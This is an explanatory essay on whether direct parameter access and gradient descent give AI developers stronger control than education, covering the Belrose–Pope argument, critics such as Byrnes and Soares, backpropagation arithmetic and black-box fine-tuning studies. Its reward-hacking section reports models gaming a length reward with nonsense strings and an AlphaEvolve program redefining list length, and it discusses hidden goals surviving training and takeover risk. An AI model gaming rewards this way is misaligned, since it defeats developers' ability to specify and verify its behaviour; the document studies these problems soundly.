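# Does direct access to every parameter make AI training a stronger form of control than education?

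## The argument and where it comes from

Most of today's AI systems are neural networks, computer programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, often billions of them, called parameters or weights. Developers start with random values and, instead of choosing new ones by hand, run a training procedure that changes them little by little until the network does something useful. Usually nobody can explain why the final values work.

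In 2023, the machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that developers have more control over an AI system than parents, teachers or governments have over a person. Training can change every parameter of a network, and the size of each change depends on that parameter's effect on the error. A teacher can change a pupil's brain only indirectly, through words, examples and rewards. Critics reply that developers can be able to change every parameter and still lack control over the goals the network learns.

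### The vocabulary of training

Training aims to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired output. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, that shows how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. In gradient descent, the computer moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, computes the gradient again, and repeats this many times. Backpropagation is the algorithm that computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network.

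An explainer on the blog Cold Takes uses noughts and crosses to illustrate a cruder method than gradient descent. The method starts with a random strategy, changes a handful of its moves until a version beats the original, and then repeats the process from that version. This is black-box optimisation, which uses only inputs, outputs and scores, so the only way to find out whether a change helps is to try it. Gradient descent is white-box optimisation, which uses the network's internal structure to calculate, before making any change, which way each parameter should move.

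The language models behind chatbots are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of human writing, and the loss is high wherever it gave the actual next word a low probability. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on narrower material, such as examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a form of fine-tuning. People compare the model's answers, a second network is trained on those comparisons to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model is then trained towards answers that the second network scores highly.

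### Turing's pupil

The comparison between training a machine and schooling a child goes back to the early years of computing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) asked how to program a computer to answer questions so well that an interrogator would take it for a human. He estimated that writing the program directly, at his own rate of work, would take about sixty people fifty years if they wasted nothing. He proposed instead writing a program like a child's mind and then educating it.

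Under that plan, Turing wrote, a learning machine's teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict the pupil's behaviour. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer wants a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. Belrose and Pope later defended a similar idea to Turing's, that a teacher can shape a pupil without being able to follow what happens inside it.

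Turing thought a teacher could achieve little with reward and punishment alone, because the amount of information the pupil receives could not exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be very sore. So the machine would also need "unemotional" channels, such as a language in which the teacher could give it orders.

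In the same paper, Turing compared the experimenter who improves a child machine to natural selection. He expected the experimenter to be faster, because a person who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would cure it. Gradient descent supplies a direction of improvement for every parameter without anyone tracing a cause, and the argument of 2023 depends on this. Turing also described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher. He thought there were probably very many satisfactory solutions, and took this as a reason to search partly at random. But if many different machines would satisfy the teacher, the teacher cannot tell from being satisfied which of them the search has produced, which is a problem for anyone who wants control.

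### The essays of 2023

Belrose, head of interpretability (the study of what a network's internal activity represents and does) at the research group EleutherAI, was the first to publish the argument. It appeared in a September 2023 essay opposing a government-imposed pause on AI research. One of Belrose's reasons was that safe AI depends on a feedback loop in which developers notice a system misbehaving, choose a correction and apply it. Belrose's "white box argument" was a reason to think that choosing and applying corrections is far easier with a network than with a child.

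A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them. Scanners pick up only coarse traces of the brain's activity, and electrodes can record from a tiny fraction of its cells. Belrose argued that if people could observe and modify everything in a brain, they could calculate which changes to the synapses would produce the behaviour they wanted. Since they cannot, they raise children with role models, rewards and punishments. Belrose found it striking how well these crude tools work, but they also fail often. Plenty of people are selfish when they can get away with it, and children sometimes do the opposite of what their parents ask because their parents asked. A neural network's developers, by contrast, can read and overwrite every parameter, so they can run gradient descent.

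The same essay also compares AI training to the brain's reward system, which directly strengthens and weakens connections as a person grows up. Belrose described this system as a crude white-box method found in nature, and credited it with producing traits that nearly all human beings share, such as empathy for friends, parental feeling and the wish for revenge. In this comparison, the AI developer acts from inside the learning process, as the reward system does, while a schoolteacher works from outside. The argument therefore combines a contrast with education and an analogy with the brain, and an objection to one may not apply to the other.

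Pope was then a doctoral student at Oregon State University. According to the university's *The conscience of AI*, he won the $50,000 first prize that same month in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, for arguing against the idea that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable and diverge from human values as they do so. He wrote a separate essay for the debate about a pause, which compared the control of AI systems with the control of people more systematically than Belrose had.

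Pope sorted the means of control into prompting, training and direct interference with thought. Prompting covers everything that works through what another mind perceives, including arguments, offers and threats. Developers decide everything that an AI system receives, and can try one prompt after another on a system that has no memory of earlier attempts. In training, they set the learning objective, decide the reward for each action, and can test the result in millions of situations, while parents and schools make haphazard changes to a small part of what a child experiences. People have few ways to interfere directly with one another's thoughts beyond drink and drugs, and the law forbids most of this interference, whereas researchers routinely alter the internal workings of networks. He expected the gap to widen because an experimenter can restore an AI system to its exact earlier state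 after every trial, and a method that works on one copy works on all of them.

This led Pope to warn that if money can buy intelligence that does whatever its owner wants, governments and large companies could centralise power further than any society has so far. He guessed that by 2023 AI systems had become roughly as controllable as people, but allowed that they might still be less so. His claim was mainly about where the methods were heading.

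By 1 December 2023, Belrose and Pope had published a joint essay, "AI is easy to control", on a new website called AI Optimists. On that date Steven Byrnes (2023), who studies how an AI that learned the way a brain does might behave, published one of the most detailed replies, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. The passages he quotes show how the joint essay combined the September arguments. Belrose and Pope described upbringing as "poking and prodding" at the brain's learning algorithms from outside. They included the point about repeatable experiments from Pope's essay and the claim from Belrose's that gradient descent would tend to take apart the circuitry behind a secret plan. They put the risk that AI causes human extinction at 1%, leaving aside deliberate misuse. They also extended the case to systems more capable than people, arguing that each controllable generation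 could help to control the next.

A later exchange clarified that the argument does not assume anyone understands the network. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Nate Soares objected that there is "a huge gap" between having a network's weights and understanding what goes on inside it, and that slow progress in interpretability undermines the hope that access to the weights offers. Pope replied that Soares had missed the point. The claim was that white-box optimisation gives better control than black-box optimisation, and Pope held that this is true even if the person running the optimiser has no idea how the system works. This position is bolder than the one Soares criticised, but also easier to test, because testing it does not depend on interpretability succeeding.

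### Where the authors stand now

Neither author appears to have withdrawn the argument. In March 2026 the podcaster Liron Shapira re-released a debate with Pope from October 2023, *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, in which Pope said that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, had been "basically solved" by human feedback and by training on human demonstrations. He compared it to car suspension. A 1960s suspension would do badly in a modern high-performance car, but engineers know how to build suspensions and can build the next one. Pope expected the methods of 2023 to work on a superintelligence well enough to avoid the extermination of humanity, though not perfectly. The re-release is evidence only of what he thought in 2023. As of April 2025, his most recent post on the discussion site LessWrong was from February 2024. In it he attacked another argument for AI catastrophe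 and conceded nothing on this one.

In a November 2024 interview on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (*Nora Belrose*), Belrose was still disputing the catastrophic scenario. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Belrose put the risk from a technical failure of alignment at 1 to 2% and expected future AI systems to be much more aligned than people because developers would have so much more control over them.

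Some researchers have moved closer to their conclusion. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* cites Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a job in AI safety believing that current strategies will be enough, and David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, whose estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction fell from 40–50% to 5–8%. The article argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. These changes of mind are weak evidence for the white-box argument in particular, because watching models behave well can make someone calmer about AI even if they have no view about gradients.

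### The argument in five premises

Belrose and Pope wrote in running prose. Put as a chain of premises, their argument is this:

1. Developers can read every parameter of a neural network and set it to any value they like. (The second of these powers is write access.)
2. The gradient gives exactly how the loss would respond to a slight change in each parameter.
3. Educators have neither power over a human learner.
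4. Training therefore hits its target more reliably than education does.
5. The target includes motives as well as outward behaviour, so training would remove a goal that ran contrary to what the developers want.

*Conclusion:* AI systems are easier to control than people, even if nobody understands their internals.

The first three premises concern access and information, and the fourth concerns results. Moving from the first three to the fourth requires the unstated assumption that a lower loss brings the developer closer to what the developer really wanted. The fifth premise requires still more. Behavioural control means reliably getting the wanted outputs in situations like those in which developers trained or tested the system. Goal control means reliably determining which learned goal the system ends up with. A learned goal is an outcome that the system's behaviour is organised to bring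 about, including in situations unlike its training. A developer could have a great deal of behavioural control and little goal control.

Hardly anyone contests premise 1. Byrnes says all sides should agree that developers can view every weight of a language model and run gradient descent on it, and that nobody can do the same even to a mouse. He thinks it equally beyond dispute that a satisfying explanation of why a model answered "apple" rather than "banana" might take decades of work. Soares's objection starts from this second point and challenges the conclusion's final claim, that control does not need understanding, rather than premise 1.

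Premise 2 is strongest when training compares each output with a known right answer. It is weaker when a reward arrives only after a long series of actions, because the usual methods can only estimate how much each step contributed to the result. This is known as the credit assignment problem. Byrnes raises a related doubt about AI systems built more like brains, where he expects a cruder process than gradient descent to do most of the editing of desires.

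Byrnes objects that premise 3 misdescribes what happens to children. In his view, people turn out kind mostly because evolution gave them drives that make them want to fit in and care about others, and parents deserve almost no credit for this. If he is right, the success of upbringing is weak evidence of what outside methods can achieve, and Belrose and Pope need to compare AI training with the innate drives instead. Byrnes adds that nobody knows how those drives work in enough detail to copy them.

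In the 2023 debate, Shapira objected to premise 4 on the grounds that feedback works only while the person giving it can tell good from bad. People can recognise an offensive sentence, but most will not know what to answer if an AI system shows them a string of DNA and asks whether to put it into an organism. Pope replied that systems become competent only where there are data to separate competent from incompetent behaviour, and that people will be able to make at least partial sense of the labels in those data. Turing's remark about many satisfactory solutions implies another difficulty, which is that training may reliably reach a low loss and still leave open which of several quite different systems it has produced. Belrose has written that developers can clearly steer behaviour very well in the training environment, but concedes that it is unsettled whether the result carries over to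 situations that training did not cover. Belrose thinks the evidence from language models suggests that it does.

The objection to premise 5 is that gradient descent exerts no pressure to remove a goal that doesn't harm the training score. Byrnes points to people, who can have a secret desire for years without acting on it and without their brains erasing it. The premise is also hard to interpret in Belrose's own terms, because Belrose regards goals as "somewhat useful fictions" for predicting what a system will do in some domains, and doubts that they are real items inside it. On that view, removing a contrary goal can only mean changing how the system would behave across a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never came up in training. Premise 5 then depends on the same question about generalisation as premise 4, with higher stakes.

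Byrnes also objects that the joint essay treats facts about present language models as evidence about future AI in general. He holds that its argument would not apply to systems that train in a substantially different way, for instance by continuing to change their own weights as they think. Belrose disagrees, maintaining that the reasoning holds wherever developers use some form of white-box optimisation. Byrnes further argues that AI takeover would remain likely even if control had an easy technical solution, because some people would not use it. A company chasing profit or a government at war may decide that the best way to get an outcome is to build an AI that strongly wants it. All five premises could be true in that case, and the developers would still have used their precise control to give the AI the wrong goal.

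## What the gradient computes, and what is exact about it

When a network gives a wrong answer, every parameter may have contributed to it. Credit assignment means working out how much each part of a learning system contributed to a result. Premise 2 relies on the way backpropagation solves this problem, using the chain rule of calculus. When one quantity affects a second and the second affects a third, the slope from the first to the third is the slope from the first to the second multiplied by the slope from the second to the third.

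### A network with two parameters

Suppose a network multiplies its input x by a parameter w1 to get an intermediate value h, then multiplies h by a second parameter w2 to get its output y, so y = w2·w1·x. If x = 2, w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 3, running the network forwards gives h = 1 and y = 3. If the right answer is 5, the loss (y − 5)²/2 is 2.

The backward pass starts at the loss and works towards the input:

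- The slope of the loss with respect to y is y − 5 = −2.
- Since y = w2·h, the slope for w2 is −2 × h = −2 × 1 = −2.
- For the same reason, the slope for h is −2 × w2 = −2 × 3 = −6.
- Since h = w1·x, the slope for w1 is −6 × x = −6 × 2 = −12.

Backpropagation saves work by computing the slope for h once and reusing it for every parameter that comes before h. In a network with a hundred layers, it computes each layer's slopes from those of the layer after it, so it never has to trace a separate route from each parameter to the loss.

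Gradient descent then moves each parameter against its slope. With a step size of 0.01, w1 goes from 0.5 to 0.62 and w2 from 3 to 3.02. The output rises to about 3.74 and the loss falls from 2 to about 0.79. Nobody has to decide how much to change each parameter. w1 moves six times as far as w2 because, at these values, a small change in w1 has six times the effect on the loss.

This kind of credit is narrower than the everyday kind because it covers only the effect of a slight change from the present values. If w2 were 0, the slope for w1 would also be 0, since changing w1 would not affect the output. The first step would leave w1 unchanged, even though w1 might matter later.

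### The price of a gradient

Without backpropagation, a developer could find the slopes by nudging one parameter at a time and running the network again each time. Each training step would then need two extra runs for the toy network, and a billion for a network with a billion parameters. A backward pass takes at most a fixed multiple of the computation of a forward run, however many parameters there are. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) reports that getting every slope takes less than six times the computation of running the function, and typically two to three times. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) traces this observation to Phil Wolfe and gives its usual name, the "cheap gradient principle".

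The backward pass needs extra memory because it uses the intermediate values from the forward pass (h, in the toy example). Malladi, Gao and colleagues found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023) that training could take up to twelve times as much memory as running the model. A graphics processor that could run a model with 30 billion parameters could train one with only 2.7 billion. These figures are for training with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent that also stores a record of past gradients.

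### Guessing from random directions

A kind of trial that takes less computation changes all the parameters at once, in a random direction. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) uses a single forward run to compute the exact slope of the loss along such a direction. Multiplying the direction by that slope gives an estimate of the whole gradient that is correct on average.

Any single estimate can be far from the true gradient, which is (−12, −2) in the toy network. Along the direction (1, −1), the slope is −12 + 2 = −10, so the estimate is (−10, 10). A small step against this estimate still lowers the loss, but it moves w2 in the wrong direction.

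A short calculation gives the typical size of the error. Let g be the true gradient, n the number of parameters, and v a direction whose n components are independent draws from a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The estimate is ĝ = (g·v)v. A Gaussian favours no direction, so one can rotate the axes until g lies along the first of them. The squared length of the estimate is then

|ĝ|² = |g|² · v₁²(v₁² + v₂² + … + vₙ²).

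The average of v₁⁴ is 3, and the average of v₁² times any other squared component is 1. The expected squared length is therefore (3 + n − 1)|g|², or (n + 2)|g|². Because the estimate averages out at g, its expected squared error is this figure minus |g|²:

E|ĝ − g|² = (n + 1)|g|².

The mean squared error of a single random estimate of the gradient is three times the gradient's squared length for the toy network, and about a billion times for a network with a billion parameters. Averaging N independent estimates divides this error by N, so with thirty estimates it would still be tens of millions of times the gradient's squared length. Backpropagation has no error on this measure apart from rounding.

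Researchers have run into this problem in practice. *Backpropagation-Free Trunk Training via the Split Forward Gradients* (2026) observes that in a model with ten million parameters, noise from the others swamps the signal for any one of them. Wang, Markou and Campbell (2025), in *Towards Scalable Backpropagation-Free Gradient Estimation*, report that such methods work poorly beyond small networks. Malladi and colleagues derive nearly the same factor as the formula above, and conclude that the largest safe step should shrink in proportion to the number of parameters, slowing training to match. By this reasoning, it should be impossible to train a large language model by guessing directions.

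### The limits of "exact"

The slopes −12 and −2 are exact for one loss, one setting of the parameters and one batch, the small sample of training data on which the computer calculates the loss at each step. All three restrictions matter for control.

If the person who wrote the target 5 had meant to write 4, backpropagation would still have returned −12 and −2, and training would have moved the network towards the wrong answer. The calculation includes no check on whether the loss measures what the developer wanted.

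A different batch can give slopes with the opposite signs. Suppose the next example has x = 1 and a right answer of 1. With the original parameters the output is 1.5, which is too high, and the slopes are 1.5 for w1 and 0.25 for w2. These slopes are as exact as the first pair, but they are positive, so a training step based on them would lower both parameters instead of raising them. Each batch gives only an estimate of the gradient on the full training data, and the many small steps of training average out these differences.

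The slopes also hold only for very small changes. If they had stayed constant, the step of 0.01 would have cut the loss by 1.48. The actual reduction was about 1.21, because the slopes change as the parameters move and the two parameters moved together. With a step ten times larger, the output overshoots to 10.88 and the loss rises from 2 to about 17.

The most important limit for the argument about control is that the gradient reflects only the inputs in the batch, while gradient descent changes how the network responds to every possible input. The step that improved the answer for x = 2 also moved the output for x = 10 from 15 to about 18.7, and the loss did not measure whether that was an improvement. Premise 2 is true as a claim about the next small change in the training loss, but premises 4 and 5 concern what a system does after many steps, in situations its training data may not have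 included.

### Fine-tuning large models without gradients

If developers' control comes from exact slopes, then training without them should work much worse. Malladi and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a method called MeZO. At each step, it picks a random direction and runs the model twice, once with all the parameters shifted slightly forwards along that direction and once with them shifted slightly backwards. It then moves the parameters by an amount proportional to the difference in loss, without running a backward pass.

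The MeZO experiments covered models with 350 million to 66 billion parameters. On a 13-billion-parameter model, MeZO or one of its variants came within 1% of ordinary fine-tuning, or beat it, on 7 of 11 tasks. On a test of judging sentiment, MeZO scored 91.4% and ordinary fine-tuning 92.0%. On a harder language test called CB, the best variant scored 69.6% and ordinary fine-tuning 83.9%. MeZO took 20,000 steps where ordinary fine-tuning took 625, but each step took much less computation, and on a 30-billion-parameter model MeZO used half as many processor-hours. A later method of the same kind, *FZOO* (2025), needed on average a third as many forward runs as MeZO.

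In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) compared a black-box method, called an evolution strategy, with reinforcement learning. An evolution strategy makes copies of a model, adds different random noise to all the parameters of each copy, and scores the copies' answers. It then moves the original model's parameters in the direction of the noise in copies that scored above average, and away from the noise in those that scored below. They used only 30 copies at a time, on models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

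The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The baselines were PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement-learning methods that use backpropagation. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The gradient in such methods depends on noisy estimates of which steps earned the reward, so the experiment compared two noisy kinds of method, one of them white-box. Every method used the same number of training evaluations.

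| Countdown accuracy (%), from Qiu and colleagues | Before fine-tuning | Best of PPO and GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3B | 3.2 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The black-box method did better on every model, but later work casts doubt on that result. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison using Qiu and colleagues' own code for the evolution strategy and a different implementation of GRPO. GRPO scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by three or four percentage points. On Countdown with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO scored 56.4% and the evolution strategy scored 53.0%. Qiu and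 colleagues had got only 14.8% from GRPO on the same model and task, so much of their margin may have come from a weak baseline. Abdi and colleagues suggest that the implementation, the settings or the way of measuring could explain the difference.

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with an evolution strategy, using the same amount of computation for each. On four sets of mathematics problems, GRPO raised the model's average single-attempt accuracy from 47.7% to 52.9%, while the evolution strategy raised it to 49.9%. When one correct answer in 32 attempts was enough, the evolution strategy led by 78.9% to 78.0%. GRPO had concentrated the model on fewer ways of solving problems. These studies suggest that the white-box method has a modest lead in first-try accuracy, much smaller than the error formula would lead one to expect.

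### Why thirty guesses can be enough

The formula measures how far an estimate lies from the true gradient, counting every direction equally. But after pretraining, the loss seems to be nearly flat in most directions, so a large error in those directions does little harm. Malladi and colleagues proved that if the loss curves appreciably in only a few directions, the slowdown depends roughly on how many such directions there are, not on the number of parameters. They assumed this condition holds for large language models because checking it directly would have taken too much computation. They also found that MeZO worked only with a prompt that made the new task resemble pretraining text.

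*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) accounts for the population of 30 by splitting each update into movement along the gradient, which is the signal, and noise. Averaging more copies shrinks the noise and leaves the signal unchanged. Noise lowers the reward only through the curvature of the landscape, so once the population is large enough to make that loss small, adding copies barely helps. Ba and colleagues found that larger models need fewer copies. Cutting the population from 64 to 16 lowered the reward by 0.035 points on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and by 0.003 on one with 3 billion.

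Pretraining may also leave a model with many useful variants close to its weights. In *Neural Thickets* (2026), Gan and Isola found that a substantial fraction of random changes to a large pretrained model improve it at a given task. They reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts curves, and contrasted it with a "needle in the haystack" regime in which good solutions lie far from the starting weights. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeats their search with 300 random changes at a time. It explains the result by the width of the region around the model in which a behaviour appears, since random changes land in a wider region more often.

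This makes black-box fine-tuning look less like an independent alternative to the gradient, because the favourable surroundings come from pretraining, which normally uses backpropagation. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, tried pretraining without it. Using a population of 1,048,576, they trained a small six-layer language model to predict text one character at a time. It reached a lower loss than a backpropagation baseline that used the same amount of data per step (3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58), but took about 180 times as many processor-hours. The baseline also had a different architecture and used plain gradient descent, which is usually weaker than Adam on language models. Training with a population of two gave much worse results.

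### Side effects

Two training methods can reach similar scores while changing the model in different ways. Ba and colleagues found that evolution strategies moved the parameters 41 to 44 times as far from their starting values as GRPO did. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) shows that the drift under evolution strategies is almost exactly a random walk, with the squared distance growing in proportion to the number of steps. GRPO's drift levelled off within about 50 steps. Most of the movement under an evolution strategy therefore seems to be leftover noise. When Ba and colleagues set the smallest changes, which made up most of the total, back to zero, the model kept most of its improvement.

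Researchers disagree about whether the extra movement does damage. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Under the evolution strategy, the score fell about 10% from its peak and kept falling after progress on Countdown had stopped. Under GRPO, it stayed steady. Ba and colleagues attribute that result to overfitting on a training set of only 200 examples. In their own runs with more data, scores on unrelated tasks mostly held up. Both groups measured abilities, so neither result shows whether random drift can weaken a model's safety training. I would still count the gradient's ability to get the same result while changing less of the model as the best evidence in these studies that it gives finer control, in addition to taking less computation.

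### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score through a shortcut the designers did not want. Qiu and colleagues looked for it by training a 7-billion-parameter model to give short answers, with a reward that depended only on length. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols when there was little or no penalty for straying from the original model. Raising the penalty stopped this. Models trained with the evolution strategy had no such penalty, but they reached similar rewards and never produced the nonsense. Their results also varied less, with a standard deviation of at most 0.008 across four runs, against 0.038 or more for GRPO.

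Their hypothesis, which still needs direct evidence, is that an evolution strategy improves the average score of many slightly altered copies of a model. A hack that works only at one precise setting of the parameters fails in most of the copies, so it adds little to the average. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that Ackermann and colleagues linked reward hacking to sharp, narrow low points in the loss landscape and reduced it by smoothing that landscape, which fits this hypothesis. The paper's own white-box remedy substantially delayed hacking by keeping updates close to the directions produced by a few training steps on clean data.

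However, black-box search doesn't generally protect against reward hacking. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes frequent reward hacking in AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves programs by having a language model rewrite them. One user found that a program had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. AlphaEvolve changes code but not the model's parameters, so this case doesn't refute Qiu and colleagues' explanation. But their evidence comes from one model and one very simple reward.

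### Efficiency or control

For fine-tuning, the evidence only partly supports Pope's claim that white-box optimisation gives better control. The gradient usually gives slightly better first-try accuracy and much smaller changes to the parameters. But random trials can also steer billions of parameters, and in the one direct test of reward hacking, the white-box method produced worse behaviour.

There is a theoretical reason to expect gradient descent and evolution strategies to have similar limits. Sarkar and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average update of an evolution strategy approaches the true gradient as the number of parameters grows, provided the noise shrinks fast enough. Both methods then follow the same gradient, so a fault in the loss pushes both in the wrong direction. With larger noise, an evolution strategy follows the gradient of a smoothed version of the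 loss, which may be why it sometimes behaves differently.

Black-box methods can train on some objectives that backpropagation cannot use directly. Malladi and colleagues trained models on the percentage of correct answers, which has no useful slope because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves it unchanged. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used an evolution strategy to make a model's reports of what it knows more consistent with its answers. The score depended on comparing replies to two separate questions, whereas standard training computes its gradient on one example at a time.

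If pretraining a small model without backpropagation takes 180 times as much compute, a developer of large models has little practical choice but to use backpropagation. The gradient is therefore essential for creating capable systems, which is different from controlling their goals.

These black-box methods still require write access to the model. Qiu and colleagues' program adds noise to every parameter, scores the altered model, subtracts exactly the same noise and tries again from the same state. No teacher can do this to a pupil. The experiments therefore keep premise 1 and drop premise 2, and after pretraining the developer loses surprisingly little by doing so. Much of a developer's advantage over a teacher at that stage may come from the power to set, restore and retest a system at will, which Pope emphasised, and less from the exact slopes that Belrose emphasised.

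## Training by reward, where credit assignment is only approximate

Premise 2 fits pretraining best. The training text contains the right next token (a word or piece of a word), so every position has its own loss, and backpropagation can trace each loss to the parameters. In reinforcement learning, or training by reward, the model writes its own answer, and a program, a person or another network scores the whole answer. Backpropagation can't trace that score to the parameters, because the model picked its tokens by random draws and the scoring, such as running code, usually has no slope.

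### The policy gradient

Developers get round this by working on the probabilities of answers. Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes answer y to a given question, and R(y) the reward for that answer. The expected reward J is the sum of p(y)R(y) over all possible answers. A slight change in the parameters alters the probabilities but leaves each answer's reward as it was, so

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇p(y).

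Since ∇p(y) = p(y) ∇log p(y), this sum is an average over the answers the model writes:

∇J = E[R(y) ∇log p(y)].

In the simplest form of policy gradient, each answer moves the parameters in the direction that would make that answer more likely, weighted by its reward. (A "policy" is the rule by which a system chooses actions.) Developers can't add up every possible answer, so they estimate the expected reward from a sample, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains.

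An estimate from a single trial can be far from the true slope of the expected reward. Suppose a model has one parameter θ and gives the right answer with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), currently 10%. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The true slope is p(1 − p) = 0.09, but a single trial gives an estimate of 0 with 90% probability and 0.9 with 10% probability. The estimates average 0.09, though no single trial gives that value.

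For any answer y the model has written, backpropagation still computes ∇log p(y) exactly, so the developer can find out how each parameter affects the probability of each token. This makes credit assignment among parameters as exact as in pretraining. But the calculation contains no information about which tokens led to the reward, so it is uncertain how much credit each token should get.

### One score for a thousand tokens

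The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the formula multiplies every token's term by the same reward. Suppose a model writes four answers of 1,000 tokens each to a mathematics problem, and only one is right. The simplest version of GRPO subtracts the group's average score of 0.25 from each answer's score. Every token in the right answer then gets a weight of 0.75, and every token in the other three gets −0.25.

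If the right answer contains a 50-token slip that the model later corrected, training reinforces the slip as strongly as the correction. One of the wrong answers may have been correct for its first 900 tokens, but training still makes all 900 less likely.

Training on many answers helps, because a harmful step turns up more often in answers that fail. Suppose such a step occurs in half of all answers, and that answers are right 30% of the time with it and 60% without it. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average score is 0.45. Subtracting that average gives the step a weight of 0.55 when the answer is right and −0.45 when it is wrong. Its average weight is 0.3 × 0.55 − 0.7 × 0.45 = −0.15, so in the long run training discourages it. But the individual weights have a standard deviation of about 0.46, so nearly 40 answers containing the step are needed to put the average two standard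 errors below zero. A piece of bad reasoning that makes no difference to the score has an average weight of zero, so training does not consistently discourage it.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, criticized training by reward on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025. He compared it to "sucking supervision through a straw", because a minute or more of work yields one number, which training then spreads over every step. He said that a person who solves a problem, by contrast, reviews the solution to work out which parts went well. He still thought the earlier methods, which only imitated people, were much worse.

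Credit assignment gets harder as tasks get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment in language models. A hard competition problem can take a model more than 20,000 tokens. In one software-engineering setup, AI agents averaged about 64 rounds of action and response and 131,000 tokens per task. If an agent makes one wrong move in round 3 and the task fails, dozens of sound later moves get the same penalty, whereas a human teacher can point to the line where a student's proof went wrong.

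### How little a score can specify

In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines applied an argument much like Turing's, that rewards carry little information, to language models. Training on worked examples supplies information roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, while a reward supplies a roughly fixed amount per answer, however long the answer is. With answers of several thousand tokens, reward training supplies about a thousand times less information per token than training on examples.

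In one experiment by Schulman and colleagues, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per attempt, the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits, about as much as a plain text file of 7,000 words. They predicted that a very small change to the model could hold all of this information, and tested this with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on to each of the network's matrices. The smallest standard version added 3 million parameters to a model with 8 billion, and it did as well as training the whole model.

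In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used rewards to train far fewer numbers, as few as 13. Fixed random matrices spread the effect of each number over many of the model's weights. Averaged over six sets of mathematics problems, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 40.3% before training, 50.1% after training 13 numbers, and 55.2% when training could change every weight. Worked examples helped much less when so few numbers were trained. On school-level problems, training 120 numbers raised the model's score from 76% to 95% with rewards, but only to 84% with worked examples.

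*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers an explanation. Pretraining supplies far more information than rewards do, but most of it concerns predicting words that don't matter to the task. The few bits in a reward all concern success, so they can produce large gains within ten training steps. But they are enough only when the model is already close to the wanted behaviour, and they could never teach it a language from scratch. Morris and colleagues note that their model's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

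A reward can therefore reliably select a behaviour that the model can already produce after pretraining. It leaves most of the model's other behaviour unspecified, and that behaviour still comes from pretraining. The explanation also assumes that the reward measures exactly what the developer wants.

### Does training adjust every parameter?

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training by reward. Between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters were unchanged, within a tiny tolerance, whereas fine-tuning on worked examples left only 6 to 15% unchanged. The parameters changed by reward training were scattered through nearly all of the network's matrices. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two of the training runs and updated only those parameters, they got nearly the same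 final models, which scored at least as well.

They took this as evidence that reinforcement learning works on a small subnetwork. Later experiments suggest that the parameters stayed unchanged because of rounding. Developers usually run these models in a number format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their own training in a more precise format. Performance was identical, and there were no longer any unchanged parameters.

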